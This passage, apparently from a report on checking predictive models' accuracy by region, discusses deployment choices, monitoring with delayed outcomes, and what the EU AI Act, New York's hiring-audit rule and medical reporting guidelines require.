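Data from about 360 patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi were enough for a large improvement. Fine-tuning worked better than local training in Ho Chi Minh City but not in Hanoi. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, found that an unchanged model could work well enough when moved between British hospitals, so a successful move within one country is weak evidence for a move abroad. According to the 2026 review of surgical models, adversarial debiasing makes models more complex and may not improve every measure of fairness.

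### Replacing radar with satellites

Most AI systems for short-range rain forecasting need ground radar, which few poor countries have. Google's Global MetNet instead uses satellite images, which are available almost everywhere. It combines images from seven weather satellites with the latest forecast from HRES, the standard physical model. Its training labels were mainly rainfall estimates from a satellite that carries its own radar and passes over each place roughly every two and a half days.

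*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* reports that from June 2023 to May 2024, Global MetNet's scores in the South mostly beat those of HRES in the North. Speed explains part of this. Global MetNet takes less than a minute to run, while HRES takes about six hours, so the best HRES forecast available for the next hour is one made for seven hours ahead.

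The developers also trained a model that only corrects the HRES forecasts to match the satellite rainfall, which is similar to recalibration. It did better than HRES but worse than Global MetNet, although the difference shrank towards 12 hours ahead. Fresh observations therefore helped more than correction, at least for the first few hours of the forecast.

Forecasts can still improve more in rich regions than in poor ones. When the developers gave Global MetNet ground radar as an extra input, forecasts improved only in places that have radar. The evaluation is also weaker in the Global South. In the United States, Europe and Japan, the developers compared forecasts with ground radar, and Global MetNet beat the physical models. Elsewhere, they tested it against the same kind of satellite estimates it trained on.

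### Where to deploy

After any repairs, the agency has four main choices:

- **Use the model everywhere.** This is reasonable if it beats the existing method even in the worst-served region. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) argues that minor differences in performance need no correction even when they are statistically significant, because they are unlikely to cause real disadvantage.
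- **Use it only where somebody has tested it.** *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) found that ten models lost little accuracy at a new British hospital trust but did poorly on international data. The drawback is that regions without data stay without the model, so the agency should start collecting labels there.
- **Use it with regional cut-offs.** This suits a model that ranks people well everywhere but gives wrong probabilities in some regions, as XGBoost seems to have done in Vietnam.
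- **Don't use it.** The unchanged British model in Hanoi is a clear case.

When staff are scarce, these choices also determine how many people each region can help. Suppose the Coast and the Hills each have 10,000 children, and 100 would die on the Coast and 500 in the Hills. Health workers can visit 2,000 children in all. In each region, the riskiest 500 children include 25% of that region's deaths, the next 500 include 15%, and the third and fourth 500 include 11% and 9%.

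| Visits in the Hills | Visits on the Coast | Deaths found if the model ranks well in both regions | Deaths found if it ranks at random in the Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 280 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 90 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 60 | 60 |

If the model underestimated risk in the Hills so badly that the two regions looked alike, a single national list would split the visits about equally and find 240 deaths. Regional recalibration would move all the visits to the Hills and find 300, without changing the order of the children within either region. The ministry may not want to leave the Coast without visits. Reserving 500 for the highest-risk children there would find 20 fewer deaths than sending every visit to the Hills, a trade-off that officials can debate openly.

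The last column matters if the model fails in the Hills. Even if the model is used only on the Coast, visits should still include the Hills, because random visits there find deaths as often as visits to the Coast's 500 highest-risk children.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

Checking a model's predictions of death before age five takes five years. In the meantime, the agency can monitor the model's inputs. Yang and colleagues compared British and Vietnamese patients with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The statistic was between 0.64 and 0.80 for respiratory rate and temperature and below 0.5 for every other input. This comparison doesn't require outcomes, so the agency can repeat it every month and also track the share of blank inputs and the share of people flagged in each region.

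Such a check might have given a warning in Kenya. Severe hypoxaemia (dangerously low blood oxygen) affected 13% of the children whose data were used to recalibrate the Malawian model and 24% of those admitted later, and deaths rose from 8.1% to 9.6%. Changes in inputs show where to check a model's accuracy first, though they don't prove that it has fallen.

A ministry could also check the model within months by comparing predicted and actual deaths in the first 28 days of life, when most of the deaths in the Bangladesh data occurred. The comparison should follow every child to the same age, because counting a week-old baby as a survivor would make the model seem to predict too many deaths.

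The agency has to wait longer to draw conclusions about a region with few deaths. If the model predicts 40 deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the count by about 6, so 60 deaths would be a clear sign of a problem. After three months, the same 50% excess would be 15 deaths against a predicted 10, which chance could plausibly explain.

Effective visits can also make an accurate model appear to overestimate risk. Suppose the model gives 100 children a 10% risk each, and visits cut their deaths from 10 to 5. A developer who recalibrated on these results would lower the predicted risk to 5%, and similar children might then lose their visits. If the programme starts later in some districts than in others, the developer can recalibrate on data from the late districts before visits begin there.

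### What to check first with little money

An agency can do a good deal before it pays for a new survey:

1. Ask staff in each region whether they could act on the model's predictions, and how quickly. If they can't, better accuracy won't help.
2. Count the test cases and the outcomes from each region, and mark regions with almost none as untested.
3. Compare each region's inputs and blanks with the training data.
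4. Add up the predicted outcomes in each region and compare the total with the official count, after asking how complete that count is. A large difference may need only a new intercept.
5. Re-check the labels of 100 or so random cases in the worst region.
6. Test the model against a simple rule on the same cases, such as visiting every newborn whose mother has already lost a child. If the model doesn't beat the rule, the agency can use the rule and spend the money on visits.

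## What laws and reporting standards ask for

Most agencies that check a model's accuracy by region do so voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to take account of the geographical setting in which people will use a system, but it does not clearly require them to report accuracy by region. Other rules are even further from requiring a geographic audit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main testing requirements to systems it classes as "high-risk". These include systems that score people's creditworthiness or assess their eligibility for public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Weather and epidemic forecasts are not among them. It is less clear whether a poverty map that selects whole villages is high-risk, because the benefits category concerns the eligibility of individuals. The Act covers systems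 sold or used in the EU, so it does not cover a model built and used in Bangladesh.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires.

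This rule is about data, and a developer can follow it without splitting the results by region. In the example at the start, a ministry's poverty model correctly classified 91.3% of households nationally but only 60% in the Hills. A developer who had included Hills households in the training and test data could argue that they had considered the setting. *Article 42* would support that argument, because it presumes that a system meets this requirement if its training and test data reflect the setting of use. The Act also doesn't define how large a setting is, so a developer might treat the whole country as one.

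Two other duties in Article 10 come closer to an audit. Developers must look for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. If a model missed sick people in a poor region, this duty might apply because of the harm to their health, even if they belonged to no protected group. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying with the Act. A region with no test cases could be such a gap, although regulators would have to decide that.

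*Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Developers must state that level and their metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also perform consistently "throughout its lifecycle", which concerns changes over time, not differences between places. The developer of the poverty model could meet the duty to state accuracy by giving the national figure of 91.3%.

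Under *Article 13*, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". The ministry would learn about the 60% only if Hills residents counted as a group and the developer thought it appropriate to include the figure. The instructions must also mention "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect accuracy. A developer who had found that Hills families leave many survey questions blank should disclose it, but one who had never compared the regions might have nothing to disclose.

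*Annex IV* has stronger wording. It lists what developers must put in a system's technical documentation "as applicable", including its accuracy overall and for specific groups. They must also explain why their metrics suit the system and include signed and dated test reports. But this documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so the ministry and the people of the Hills might not see it.

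The Act also limits how far developers can adjust their tests to fit the results. Article 9 requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", as reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A developer who followed this rule could not switch from AUROC to the Brier score after seeing that it gave better results for the Hills, but could still set a single threshold for the whole country.

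### What the 2026 amendments changed

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
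| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A poverty model that a European ministry launched today could run for more than three years before any of these duties applied.

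The Omnibus did not change the wording on geographical settings, accuracy or performance for specific groups. However, it allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for products whose safety laws give at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which products qualify, so some medical models may follow different testing rules.

The Omnibus also moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new Article 4a, and extended them to organisations that use AI systems as well as developers. Sensitive data include ethnic origin and health, so they cover the diagnoses needed to audit a disease model, but usually not a person's region or household wealth. Article 4a allows the audit to use diagnoses if other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough.

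Two conditions in Article 4a make outside audits harder. An organisation that relies on the article can't give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor would need another legal basis to see the records, or could send the organisation a program to run on its own computers and receive only the totals for each region. Keeping those totals after deleting the records would let the next auditor tell whether a gap has narrowed. Article 4a also states that it does not oblige users of AI systems to look for bias.

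### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires the auditor to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the categories that employers already report to the federal government. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio.

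Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 applicants from two boroughs and selects 290:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Manhattan | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Bronx | 600 | 130 | 22% | 0.54 |

The rule requires the first two rows but not the last two, so the published audit would show nearly equal treatment. The impact ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that selected applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group, although its selections would be unrelated to how well applicants would do the job.

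According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, auditors may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. This avoids noisy ratios, but a similar exemption in a geographic audit could exclude many regions. Bangladesh has 64 districts, so the average district would have 1.6% of the data. A better rule would keep small regions in the report and show their margins of error. The New York rule also requires auditors to state how many people they left out because their category was unknown, and a geographic audit could do the same for cases with no recorded location.

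### Rules where resources are scarce

Several countries where governments and aid agencies use predictive models have data protection laws that cover automated decisions. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, described by Jafta and colleagues, restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated profiling. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a similar protection. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, and the national authority may audit a system for discrimination if its operator withholds information as a trade secret. India's 2023 law requires organisations to keep personal data complete, accurate and consistent when they are likely to use the data for a decision about the person.

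These provisions do not require anyone to measure a model's accuracy, nationally or by region. Most apply only if no person takes part in the decision, so they may not cover a programme in which a health worker reviews the model's list. A right to challenge one decision also does little to reveal a regional gap in accuracy. A Hills family that the model wrongly classified as well off could ask for a review, but it would not know that the model had also misclassified 40% of the other households there.

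The World Health Organization has addressed the problem more directly, though its guidance is not binding. In 2021 it warned that health AI trained mainly on data from high-income countries may not work well for people in low- and middle-income settings. In 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose systems that handle text, images and other data. It recommended that independent auditors assess the widely used ones and publish the effects by type of user, such as by age, race or disability, but it did not list region as an example.

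### Reporting guidelines for prediction models

Medical researchers have more specific guidelines for publishing prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, asks them to report the number and location of the centres that supplied the data, how they addressed fairness, and the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. It asks for differences in performance between clusters, such as hospitals or regions, only "if examined", so a researcher who never compared regions can follow that item without reporting anything.

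TRIPOD-Cluster, from 2023, is closer to a geographic audit. It covers studies whose data come from several hospitals, regions or countries, and calls for reporting how much a model's performance varies between them, but not whether that variation follows wealth. Readers can judge the variation better if a study also gives the number of outcomes in each region, as the Bangladesh study did but the text of the Finnish one did not.

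Authors often leave out even the basic items. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked 152 articles from 2018 and 2019 against the original 2015 version of TRIPOD. The median article followed 39% of the items, and only about 6% of the articles fully reported their model's performance. These articles predate TRIPOD+AI, so the figures can't show how often authors now follow its advice on subgroups. But the original checklist alone was evidently not enough to make most authors report even overall performance fully.

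### The Royal Statistical Society's proposals

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (March 2026) argues that a single accuracy figure can mislead without measures of uncertainty or robustness. The Society wants regulators to adopt a common statistical framework that requires uncertainty estimates, subgroup analysis and robustness tests. For high-stakes systems, it also wants evidence on whether the data in use resemble the training data and on how well the system performs when they don't. This would apply to a British hospital model used in Vietnam. The Society's example of poor practice is live facial recognition, for which some performance claims lack confidence intervals or results by demographic group.

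The recommendations are for the UK and don't mention regional wealth or set a minimum number of cases for each subgroup. A regulator who requires subgroup analysis also needs to require uncertainty intervals, because without them small regions would produce many false alarms.

Flynn (2026), in *Royal Statistical Society AI task force says*, reports that the Royal Statistical Society's AI task force published a second paper, *AI Regulation Needs Statistics*, that summer. In a letter to the UK's AI minister, the Royal Statistical Society (2026) described variation in performance as one of the statistical questions central to AI governance.

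Jafta and colleagues quote the Society with approval but disagree with its suggestion that regulators could combine accuracy, fairness and other requirements into a single score, with statistical tests providing "objective thresholds". They compare a single fairness score to the average patient temperature in a hospital where half the patients are freezing and half have a fever. They would standardise the audit procedure but not the threshold. For geographic audits they have the better argument, because a fixed threshold does not account for how few deaths some regions record.

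They also want regulators to decide openly when a system may treat people differently because of where they live. Insurers can reasonably charge more for flood cover in a rainy area than in a desert, but a lender should not lower an applicant's credit score for living in a poor neighbourhood.

### What a report should contain

None of these texts asks auditors to compare accuracy with regional wealth, so an auditor has to add that comparison, along with the source of the wealth figures. The rest of a good report can draw on existing rules and guidelines:

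1. The places where the agency will use the model, and the regions into which the auditor divided them (Article 10 of the AI Act, on the geographical setting).
2. The accuracy measures and any pass mark, with the date on which the auditor fixed them (Article 9).
3. The reason for choosing those measures (Annex IV).
4. The accuracy in every region, with a confidence interval (TRIPOD+AI) and the variation between regions (TRIPOD-Cluster).
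5. The regions with too few cases to test (Article 10, on data gaps), and the number of cases with no recorded location (the New York rule, on people whose category is unknown).
6. How far each region's data differ from the training data (the Royal Statistical Society's recommendation on high-stakes systems).
7. Known local conditions that lower accuracy, such as missing records (Article 13).
8. How much regional variation the regulator had declared acceptable, and what the audit cannot establish (the protocol by Jafta and colleagues).
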